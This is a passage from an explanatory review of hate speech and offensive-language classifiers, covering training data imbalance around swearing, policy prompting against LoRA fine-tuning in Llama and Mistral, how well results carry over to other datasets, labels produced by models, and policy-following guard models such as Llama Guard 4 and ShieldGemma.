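Training can do more than a new cutoff because it can change what a model bases its labels on. To weaken the link between swearing and the offensive label, developers could add harmless posts with swearing, or offensive posts without it, to the training data. They may need many. In OLID's training data, 84% of the 1,320 tweets with swear words are offensive. Lowering that to 28%, the share among the other tweets, would take about 2,640 more harmless tweets with swearing, twice the number of tweets with swearing that OLID has now. Complete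 balance might also overcorrect, since swearing is some evidence that a post is an insult.

No published test seems to have added such examples to a large language model's training and then measured its errors on harmless swearing. The nearest equivalent is HaloGuard's training on harmless counterparts to harmful prompts.

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) is the closest test of training a model to separate hate from mere offence. Llama 3.1 8B first decided, without any policy, which of 500 Davidson tweets to remove (150 hate speech, 200 offensive and 150 neither). The researchers then gave it a new policy, either in the prompt or through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and measured how many of the original decisions changed.

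Without a policy, Llama removed 373 of the tweets. With a permissive policy in the prompt, which forbade only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, it removed 183. At least 33 of those 183 can't have been hate speech according to their gold labels. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's removals to 147. For Mistral 7B, the prompt reduced removals from 414 to 110, and fine-tuning reduced them to 149.

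Barreto and colleagues count every unchanged removal as a failure, so by their measure fine-tuning made Mistral worse. But both fine-tuned models removed very close to 150 tweets, the number labelled hate speech, as expected if they had learned to remove hate speech and allow the rest. The totals don't show which tweets they removed, however.

The same problem affects the results for a restrictive policy, which forbade slurs and offensive language whatever the intent. Fine-tuning appeared to fail badly, since it changed only 27 of the 127 tweets that Llama had allowed. The published percentages imply this breakdown:

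| Gold label | Allowed without a policy | Removed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4 | 3 |
| Offensive | 24 | 19 |
| Neither | 99 | 5 |

After fine-tuning, Llama removed most of the tweets that broke the policy and left nearly all the harmless ones alone. With the policy only in the prompt, it removed 61 of the 127 tweets, and at least 33 of those 61 were neither hateful nor offensive. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Llama to tell the two kinds of tweet apart, which the prompt alone did not.

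### Carrying over to new data

The training and test tweets in that experiment came from the same dataset, so a model could do well by learning that dataset's particular vocabulary. Girón and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models also work on other datasets. This table gives the AUC of systems trained on HateXplain.

| System | HateXplain | Stormfront | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.866 | 0.777 | 0.600 |
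| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.924 | 0.670 | 0.524 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.831 | 0.950 |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.830 | 0.923 | 0.947 |

Fine-tuned Mistral was excellent on HateXplain and barely better than chance on HateCheck. The HateCheck result may come from a faulty run, because the same model reached 0.954 on HateCheck after training on Stormfront, and Gemma's training on HateXplain carried over well. At least one other run clearly went wrong. DeBERTa, a small model, scored 0.149 on HateXplain itself, so it ranked most harmless posts above hateful ones.

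The choice of training data also matters. When both were trained on Measuring Hate Speech, a larger and more varied dataset, fine-tuned Mistral averaged 0.910 on the other four datasets and the checklist averaged 0.897. The checklist's results varied less with the training set, but fine-tuning on good data could match its scores.

Developers often save money by having a language model label the training data for a new classifier, which can then learn the model's mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found this with TikTok comments on immigration. Comments on border control were four to five times as common among the false positives of classifiers trained on model labels as in the test set overall. For a classifier trained on human labels, they were 2.4 times as common. The test set had only about 11 such comments, so the exact ratios mean little. A labelling model that flags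 swearing too often could pass on that error in the same way.

Keeping only the texts on which two models agree is not a reliable safeguard. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) warns that agreement doesn't show a label is right, and that the filter may discard the difficult cases where human judgement is most useful. Two models that both react to swear words would agree on the train complaint.

### Guard models that read a policy

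*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes two ways to give a guard model an operator's own rules, here those of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms, but an operator can replace the list with other categories and definitions. Shieldstral 1.0, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, takes any policy as an instruction. It is prompted with a separate question about each of ten harms, and the post counts as safe if every score is below 0.5.

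With such a model, an operator could write a rule that allows swearing unless it attacks someone, but the model might not follow it. In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang could steer only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and more explicit definitions had little effect on those systems' decisions.

The policy can also be ambiguous. ShieldGemma's hate speech rule forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether a friendly post with a reclaimed slur breaks the rule. Operators can rewrite that rule, but they can't do the same with WildGuard. It returns only yes-or-no verdicts on whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply is a refusal, and its output doesn't include the rule behind each verdict.
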